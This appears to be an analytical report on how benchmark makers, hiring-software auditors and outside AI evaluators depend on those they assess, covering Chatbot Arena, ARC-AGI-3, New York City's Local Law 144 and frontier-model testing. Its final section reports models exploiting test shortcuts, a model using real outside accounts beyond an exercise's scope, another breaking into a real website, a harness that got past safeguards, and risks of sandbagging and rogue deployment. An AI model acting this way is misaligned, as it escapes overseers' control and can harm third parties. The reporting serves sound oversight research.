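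Developers can help find such errors, since a strong model's disagreement with the answer key is a good clue that the key is wrong. But a developer has more reason to challenge questions its model failed than to report mistakes in the key that helped the model pass. Letting developers flag errors is reasonable as long as someone else decides on each correction and checks the questions that no developer has challenged.

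Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a newer benchmark, Open Problems, of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. No developer can have seen the answers, because none existed when Epoch chose the questions. An editorial board reviews each question for mathematical interest, and Epoch includes it only if a computer can check a proposed solution. OpenAI is also involved in this benchmark, as the second of its 2026 engagements is for the "Verifier", but a computer check leaves much less room for discretion than a human grader would.

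### Chatbot Arena and the best of many tries

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, so there is no answer key to leak. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. On the usual scale, a model with score *A* beats one with score *B* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)). A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52%.

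Developers could still influence which scores the public saw. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests and found that Arena let companies test several unreleased variants of a model anonymously and publish only the one they preferred. Of the private variants tested between January and March 2025, they counted 27 from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta tested all of its variants shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models.

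Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because each score contains random error from which visitors turned up and what they asked. Suppose ten variants have the same true level *μ*, and their scores vary around it independently, following a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. Each variant has an even chance of scoring above *μ*, so the chance that all ten score below it is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. The best score will therefore almost certainly overstate the true level, and its expected value is *μ* + 1.54*σ*.

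How many points this adds depends on *σ*. Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model to Arena twice without disclosing that the two copies were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of roughly ±21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, *σ* was about 11 points. More votes reduce *σ*, so the table also shows the effect for a *σ* of 5.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score | Points if *σ* = 11 | Points if *σ* = 5 |
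|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56*σ* | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54*σ* | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00*σ* | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25*σ* | 25 | 11 |

In its reply, Arena put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the last row if *σ* is 5. Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains from a simulation, including about 100 points from ten variants. Arena objected that they had chosen the simulation's variance arbitrarily. The objection is sound, because a 100-point gain from ten variants would need a *σ* of about 65, far more than the scoring error in their own experiment. Variants could differ that much in real quality, but then most of the winner's lead would reflect that difference.

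Arena also dismissed the test with identical models, saying that the two margins of error overlapped and the 17-point difference was ordinary noise. The difference was noise, but a company that can pick its best score benefits from noise, so Arena's reply doesn't answer the criticism. Four other models ranked between the two identical copies, and a developer would certainly notice a gain of four places, even though a user would barely notice a 52% win rate.

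Arena's better argument is that the bias fades as new visitors vote on the released model. How fast it fades depends on whether Arena keeps the votes from private testing. If it discards them, the bias disappears immediately. If it pools 3,000 private votes with 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the bias remains, and it takes 27,000 new votes to reduce the bias to a tenth of its original size. The bias is strongest in the first days after a launch, when a high rank is most valuable to the company.

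Singh and colleagues also had a stake in the dispute. Several worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this along with the private variants they had submitted for their experiments. Arena said that any company could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. It also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly in a future version that all developers could test multiple variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear.

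Private testing gives developers data as well as scores, since they can collect the prompts that visitors send to their models. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mix containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that an AI model judges ArenaHard and that the result doesn't show how real people would vote. The experiment suggests that a company with many variants on Arena collects data that is useful for training models to do well there, though it doesn't measure the gain on the live leaderboard.

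### Llama 4 and Arena's current rules

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in early April 2025. This puzzled users because the model they could download seemed worse than others ranked below it. The version on Arena was a different one, "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized for human preference. They released more than 2,000 of the model's contests for public inspection, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and tightened their rules.

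This was a more serious problem than lucky scores. Voters may really have preferred the experimental Maverick, in which case more votes would not have corrected its rank. But the score was for a model that the public could not get. An auditor faces the same risk whenever a company supplies a special copy of its system for testing.

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says that a developer that wants a score at launch for a model tested before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the tested and released versions differ. It also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version, and keeps a public list of models it has retired.

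Arena did not adopt the main recommendation from Singh and colleagues, which was to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. Once Arena starts testing a released model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. For an unreleased model, Arena shares the result privately with the developer, who may withdraw the model partway through testing. There are decent reasons for this, since companies want feedback on unfinished work and might stop submitting it if every failure became public. But publishing just the number of variants a company tested would reveal very little about its plans and would help readers judge how much of a narrow lead might be luck.

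### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the organization ARC Prize. A model gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline, so a score of 70% does not mean that the model finished 70% of the games.

A model needs a harness to play ARC-AGI-3, software that shows it the board, carries out its moves and determines what it remembers between turns. ARC Prize built one deliberately plain harness for all models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that this harness handicapped the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an official score of 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted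 the oldest part of the history once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize responded that its official scores excluded such provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with and without those settings and announced that it would report both scores from then on (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100% (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). That run used the setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain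 Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models | Who reported the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games only | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | ARC Prize |

Both scores can be legitimate because they measure different things. The standard setup shows how models from different companies compare when they all have the same minimal tools. The adapted setup shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it, which is closer to what a customer will experience. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. Meta's second place on Arena, by contrast, belonged to a version that customers could not use.

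Both setups can favor some models over others. A harness that discards reasoning most disadvantages models trained to rely on it, even though it treats every model alike. A score from the adapted setup is comparable with a rival's only if the rival's model was also tested with its own developer's features.

Readers need both figures because each one alone is misleading. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra put the 99.9% near the top, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the company had used it to declare the arrival of human-level AI. Comparing that 99.9% with the older model's official 7.8% suggests an improvement of 92 points, but the improvement on the standard setup was 55 points, which is still enormous. The adapted scores also hide the progress from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, because there was almost no room left above 99.9%, while the standard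 score rose by more than seven points. The standard score alone, however, would lead readers to greatly underestimate what the model can do in an ordinary product.

ARC Prize also published GPT-6 Astra's scores at all six levels of reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one. Both headline figures were the highest of the six, so choosing the best run made the model look a little better here too, but readers can see how much difference the choice made. ARC Prize also ran the tests itself, so OpenAI could argue for its preferred conditions but could not decide which results were published.

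### How benchmark makers earn money

Arena began as an academic project and earned nothing in its first two and a half years, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. In September 2025 it started selling detailed analyses of models' performance to AI developers and other businesses. The service's annualized revenue was $30 million by December and more than $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). Roof and Drew list OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Some of Arena's revenue therefore comes from companies that it ranks. Customers pay by usage, so one that is unhappy with its rank could quickly cut its spending.

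When it turned commercial, LMArena, as Arena was then called, promised never to sacrifice community trust or good science to make money. Its design offers some protection against favoritism, because Arena cannot tell millions of visitors which anonymous answer to prefer. It has also published its ranking software and some of its data, so outsiders can check part of the calculation. Favoritism would be more likely in decisions the voters don't make, such as how often a model appears, when Arena retires it and how many private variants a company may test. Singh and colleagues criticized these decisions in April 2025, before Arena had sold anything, so revenue from customers can't explain the practices they described. But Arena already needed developers' cooperation to get new models early.

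Smaller benchmark makers may be more vulnerable to pressure from AI developers. Design Arena had about 5.3 million users in August 2026 but around ten employees, and Sacra says most of its revenue comes from a few large customers. AI developers pay it for private evaluations and for benchmarking on launch day. Losing one developer's business could force a company that size to cut jobs, whereas Epoch's grants would probably let it survive a dispute with OpenAI.

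Owning part of a benchmark maker can create a closer tie than buying from it, because an investor shares in its profits and can't sell a stake in a private company as easily as a customer can change suppliers. Meta bought a large minority stake in Scale AI in June 2025, in a deal valuing the company at $29 billion. Scale mainly sells labeled data for training AI, but it also publishes leaderboards that compare models from Meta and its rivals. The stake doesn't show that Scale has favored Meta's models, and doing so would damage Scale's reputation. Still, readers of a Scale leaderboard should be able to see Meta's stake beside the scores, just as readers of FrontierMath can now see OpenAI's funding.

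Gasser and colleagues recommend using several evaluators with different incentives, so that no single relationship can distort the overall assessment. Buyers can already do this for the most capable models, which appear on many benchmarks. If a model ranks near the top of a leaderboard whose owner sells services to the model's developer, a buyer can check how it does on a grant-funded test. A large difference would be a good reason to ask which version of the model each organization tested and under what conditions, though it wouldn't prove bias, since the two tests may measure different abilities.

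## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly "bias audit" of certain AI tools that employers use to screen job applicants. The city council passed it in late 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes it as the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's rules specify the calculations, so employers cannot choose how their auditors measure bias. In the EU's platform audits, by contrast, each company supplies its own definitions.

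Employers and employment agencies may not use one of these tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. They must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of their website and tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. Most employers lease the tools from software vendors, but the legal duty falls on the employer. The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law, with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

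### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that produces a score, ranking, recommendation or other "simplified output" and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the second phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

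Whether the law applies therefore depends on the employer's hiring process as well as the software. Suppose two employers use the same program to score résumés. One gives the score a weight of 40% and the interview and references 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the interview 40% and the score and references 30% each, so it doesn't need one unless the score can overrule the rest. Applicants can't see these weights, and many employers have probably never written them down.

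Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets the "substantially assist" test, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge that decision. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules and found that vendors had pushed for narrower definitions. Civil society groups wanted the city to drop the test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, but the city kept it.

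### How the city's formula works

The auditor first works out a selection rate for each group, which is the share of the group's applicants who move forward in the hiring process. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If an employer's tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women for interviews, the public summary would include these figures:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
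|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 80 | 24 | 30% | 0.75 |

US federal regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning an unequal effect on a group, intended or not. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it or any other passing score. The employer in the example could publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. In one of the city's own illustrations, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and an audit with that result satisfies the law.

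The ratio also comes without a margin of error. Selecting two more women would raise it from 0.75 to 0.81. The 10-point gap between the two rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

For tools that score applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor uses a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, which makes 23 ratios in the city's résumé-screening example. The law does not require any calculation for age or disability.

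An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the résumé example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for 17 Native American women among 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit it. The exception has a good statistical reason, since the tool selected seven of those women and selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The auditor must also explain the omission and report the group's size and selection rate, so readers can still calculate the ratio. But the exception mostly affects Indigenous applicants, whose numbers are often small, and a tool could disadvantage them for years without any audit having to report the ratio.

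### What the employer still controls

The rules define an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on the issues in the audit. They disqualify anyone who "is or was involved in using, developing, or distributing" the tool. They also disqualify anyone who, "at any point during the bias audit", has an employment relationship with the vendor or with an employer that uses the tool, or has a "direct financial interest or a material indirect financial interest" in either.

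The bar on auditors who helped build the tool has no time limit, which is a strong protection against self-review. The limits on jobs and financial interests are much weaker because they apply only during the audit. A firm could advise an employer on other matters until the day before the audit and resume the day after, whereas the DSA bars related services for 12 months on either side. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, since otherwise no auditor could be paid. Auditors need no credential, and an employer can choose one without anyone's approval. The employer can also leave the arrangements to the vendor, as in the city's résumé example, where the employer asks the vendor for an audit and the vendor gives the auditor the data.

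The audit must normally use "historical" data, meaning data from real use of the tool. An employer can rely on data pooled from several employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, and the summary must include the reason and the source of the data.

These rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. They also give little guidance on which applicants to include. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

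### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, acting like job seekers and spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit report.

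The 95% of employers for which the students found no report didn't necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might have hidden the report too well for the students to find. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it hasn't. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers emailed.

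The researchers then asked the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The law therefore changed some behaviour, but nobody knows whether the human reviewers who replaced the tools were any fairer.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, scored below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Employers have a clear motive to withhold low ratios, which could help rejected applicants sue, while the fine for a single continuing violation could not exceed $547,500 a year even if the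 city imposed the maximum every day.

The results look worse in a later, larger collection by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025). *Auditing the Audits* covers every report they could find up to November 2024, which came to 44 reports on 116 audits, each of one tool and one type of job. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a full audit has many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to be included in the 53%. If each of 23 ratios had an independent 9-in-386 chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one such ratio.

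### Comparable figures and their flaws

The fixed formula allowed Gerchick and colleagues to combine audits by 11 firms into one dataset. To do the same with the EU's platform audits, a reader would first have to reconcile each company's definition of "timely". A fixed formula also leaves an auditor less room to favour a client in the calculation itself. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that Eticas, an audit firm, built to perform the required tests.

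Even so, auditors did not all apply the formula the same way. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was higher than 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In the example above, dividing the men's rate by the women's would give 1.33.

Missing data was a bigger problem. Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. The rules require the auditor to report how many applicants have missing data but not to estimate the effect. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the ratios. If *n* applicants are known to be women, the tool selected *s* of them, and the sex of another *x* applicants is unknown, the women's true selection rate could be anywhere from *s* /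 (*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*). With 40 applicants of unknown sex in the example, the women's rate could range from 20% to 53%, and the ratio from 0.50 to 1.33 if the men's rate stays at 40%.

That range is deliberately extreme, since it allows every unknown applicant to be a woman. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios they could examine might really be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. An auditor could calculate such ranges for every client with almost no extra work, and a reader would learn more from them than from a ratio given to three decimal places.

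Using the median score as the cut-off can also hide disparities. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate. Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs. Pooling data from several employers adds to the problem by mixing different cut-offs and different jobs. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share some results, so a JetBlue applicant could not tell how much of the data came from JetBlue.

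About 16% of the reports used some kind of test data, which gave the least informative results. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results could not show anything about the hiring tool, even if the auditor applied the formula correctly. In another, every group had the same selection rate.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, whose authors have performed audits under the law, argues that purely mathematical measures cannot capture the effects of biased software or prevent discrimination. That is right, but it is a reason to add to the city's metric rather than abandon it. A standard ratio calculated at the cut-off the employer actually uses, with a range to account for missing data, would still be comparable between audits and be much more informative.

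### How auditors described their work

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. *Code & conduct* (2024), published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, used the findings to advise lawmakers. The institute concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of outside audits that made hiring fairer.

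The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, some performed it, some also advised on how to fix the results, and some certified that another firm had done the audit properly. Several thought an auditor could give advice and still be independent, while others refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some employers did early audits in-house, arguing that another of their departments was independent. The final rules appear to forbid this, since staff in any department have an employment relationship with the employer.

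Getting data was the most common difficulty. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and has no duty to share them. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". Another had a client that had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split between men and women. Some auditors guessed race or sex from names, which the law prohibits.

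These accounts come from a small group, and not every firm with a published audit agreed to take part. They are still useful because they describe what happened before publication, which readers of the reports can't see. Several auditors said the law had prompted clients to keep better records and to discuss how they used AI, and some clients who had been slow to share data gave full access once the first results suggested a problem.

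### The Comptroller's audit and changes in 2026

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. The Comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

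That gap qualifies the argument of *Null Compliance*. Outsiders may be unable to prove a violation, but government reviewers found many more possible violations by checking more carefully. The law's weakness therefore came partly from poor enforcement and partly from the freedom it gives employers.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and they advise employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers take the advice. The firm produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The law firm DLA Piper gave similar advice in January 2026.

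Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited them from using it in a discriminatory way (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). New York City's law, by contrast, requires employers to measure and publish unequal results but doesn't itself forbid them.

### Weak independence or weak coverage?

Most of the failures happened before an auditor's independence could matter. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 had decided they didn't need an audit, and stricter independence rules would have made no difference to them. Other employers paid for audits and kept them private. Their auditors may have done honest work, but the employers controlled publication and had little reason to fear a fine. As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

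More than half of the published audits contained a ratio below 0.8, which shows that auditors chosen by employers or vendors do sometimes report unwelcome figures. The formula probably helped, because an auditor who has to report 23 ratios can't easily leave out a bad one. Some auditors also added their own verdicts, which gave them more discretion. One declared that tools had "passed" its standards, even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone. Its clients may have kept the failures private, but an auditor that sets its own pass mark and hopes for repeat business also has a reason to be lenient.

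Weak independence is harder to rule out as a cause of poor data. An auditor who accepts random scores or an assumed 50/50 split may be trying to please a client, may be incompetent, or may have no better data, and readers can't tell which from the reports. Requiring a credential might exclude incompetent auditors, but it wouldn't give the others access to the vendor's records.

The best reforms would therefore start with coverage. *Null Compliance* recommends applying the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the city before using a tool, and would keep every report in a public archive. Both changes would make auditor independence more important. Employers with the most biased tools can currently avoid publishing an audit. If they had to publish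 one, they would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient auditor, and the current rules would let them hire that auditor.

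## Outside evaluators chosen by frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have mostly decided for themselves whether an outsider examines a model before its release. An evaluator they turn away usually cannot test the model until the public can use it. New York City employers also choose who audits their hiring software, but the law requires them to have an audit.

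A small group of organizations evaluates AI models for frontier developers. OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, in a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. METR, a Californian non-profit, measures what AI agents can do on their own and studies whether developers might lose control of them. Apollo specializes in detecting scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. These organizations' evaluations are usually narrower than a full audit, and the developer decides whether to release the model.

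### From invitation to publication

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that companies bring in outside evaluators at the times and to the depth they expect to be most useful. The developer therefore chooses the evaluator, the model and the timing, and the evaluator can accept or decline.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the agreements its evaluators sign. In one passage, confidential information includes even the contract's own terms and the evaluator's "Work Product", meaning its results. The evaluator may use those results for non-commercial research, but needs OpenAI's written approval to publish anything. OpenAI says it checks submissions for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Those are reasonable grounds, but the published passages don't limit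 OpenAI to them, so an evaluator whose results embarrass OpenAI has to trust it to apply them fairly.

Another passage, apparently from a different agreement, is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial work on models that are already public. Neither term would help an evaluator who finds a serious problem a week before launch. The passage also lets the evaluator disclose whatever a law or court order requires, so legislators could require disclosure of some of this information without anyone rewriting the contracts.

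OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, in money or in credits for using its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some evaluators decline payment. Paid evaluators can still hope for repeat business, as can platform auditors under the EU's ban on result-based fees.

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier companies' employees. Most of its income comes from donors, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. However, it accepts "significant free tokens" from developers, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Tokens are the units of text by which developers charge for their models. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by the Claude developer Anthropic, says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR charges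 no fee, so it meets the financial condition better than most auditors could. Whether it meets the operational condition depends on how much of its work would stop without the free tokens. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments.

The developer then decides what the evaluator sees. By default, OpenAI provides models and information that it intends to make public, and it provides more if it thinks a test requires it. For GPT-5, it gave some evaluators a version with fewer safeguards, which shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. It also let several evaluators read the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering. Sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test, may be visible only in the chain of thought.

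Evaluators have the most freedom during testing, when OpenAI expects them to apply their own methods. OpenAI then reviews the evaluator's draft and puts its own summary in the system card, the document it publishes with a new model. METR, Apollo and the security-testing firm Irregular have all published separate reports on OpenAI models after such a review, so OpenAI does approve some. But readers can't tell what the review removed from a published report, and they wouldn't know about a report that OpenAI never approved.

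Evaluators also restrict information among their own staff to protect their access. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to its unreleased model by a codename. Developers have good reason to want this, but it means fewer colleagues can question a finding.

### What developers want from outsiders

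The Frontier Model Forum describes three uses for outside assessors, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation. They offer very different amounts of independence.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. The assessor might rerun a few tests, ask whether a test of biology knowledge measures the ability to build a weapon, or look for gaps between the evidence and the conclusion. OpenAI used outside assessors this way before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. To estimate what a malicious user could achieve, OpenAI had trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible. It asked the assessors to review this method because few organizations outside the big laboratories could repeat the work. OpenAI changed its procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.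 Readers could therefore see where OpenAI and the assessors disagreed, which they rarely can when a developer only acknowledges its reviewers.

In robustness work, assessors use their own methods or try to break the model's safeguards. This is the closest of the three to an independent audit, because the developer doesn't design the test. But the Forum says a company's own staff can do some of it if they are sufficiently independent of the team that built the safeguards. Their work may be useful, but calling it "third-party" contradicts every definition in the first section.

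Supplementation means lending expertise to the developer's internal team. A virologist might help design the company's test for biological weapons. The company gets a better test, but if the virologist later confirms that the test is sound, she is reviewing her own work. A press release saying that a company "worked with outside experts" could refer to any of the three.

The Forum wants assessors to get only the minimum information necessary, so that training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay secure. Security is a good reason for limits, since a stolen model can't be recalled. But the developer decides what is necessary. The Forum says that repeating a test may require a near-identical model and a full record of the original procedure, which assessors often can't get. It also acknowledges that there are few qualified assessors and no settled way to fund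 them.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is more specific about method. OpenAI wants each report to state whether it tests a claim about what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models. OpenAI also wants the report to describe the harness around the model and how the evaluator looked for problems such as leaked answers, broken questions and sandbagging.

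Two of its examples show how much these choices can matter. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in a simulated cyberattack, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's "time horizon" at about 13 hours, meaning that the model could complete, with a given reliability, tasks that take a person that long. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut in the test. If a safety rule had set a limit of 8 hours, the reviewers' judgment would have decided whether GPT-5.4 exceeded it.

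OpenAI also asks evaluators to test its models at least once with Codex, its own coding tool, and sends them advice on getting the best performance. In a safety test, this advice tends to make the model look more dangerous, so it does not seem self-serving, but on a public benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3, it raises a score that OpenAI advertises. Evaluators can reasonably follow the advice as long as they also try their own setups. For example, UK AISI built a custom harness for GPT-5.5 that got past the model's safeguards on all the malicious requests in the test.

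The playbook gives good advice on measurement but doesn't cover the commercial terms. It allows evaluators to omit details for security or confidentiality reasons without specifying who judges those reasons. AEF-1, a proposed minimum standard covered in the next section, addresses commercial terms.

Developers gained another argument for supervising outside tests in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of two evaluations. In a UK AISI exercise with internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol used real outside accounts and services while trying to break into a simulated network. In a test by Irregular, a configuration error connected models to the internet, and one broke into a real website whose address matched the name of the fictional target. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with its partners on the scope of tests, internet access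 and lowered safeguards. Someone has to set these conditions, and a developer knows its model's abilities well. But a developer that can veto internet access or lowered safeguards can also prevent the tests most likely to produce alarming results. A reasonable compromise would be to let the developer insist on containment and require the evaluator to report any test the developer refused.

### Access that depends on goodwill

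METR has openly described how its need for companies' goodwill affected its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

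The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements. They could still redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the project without METR disclosing it. The published report therefore might not reveal whether a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn because it disliked its private results.

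METR says its work relies on strong relationships with companies, which influenced both the exit option and its judgment about which redactions to challenge. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers may have lost little from the omitted claims, since many careful authors would cut weak ones. They lost more from the lack of comparisons, because a customer or regulator would want to know which company had the weakest controls.

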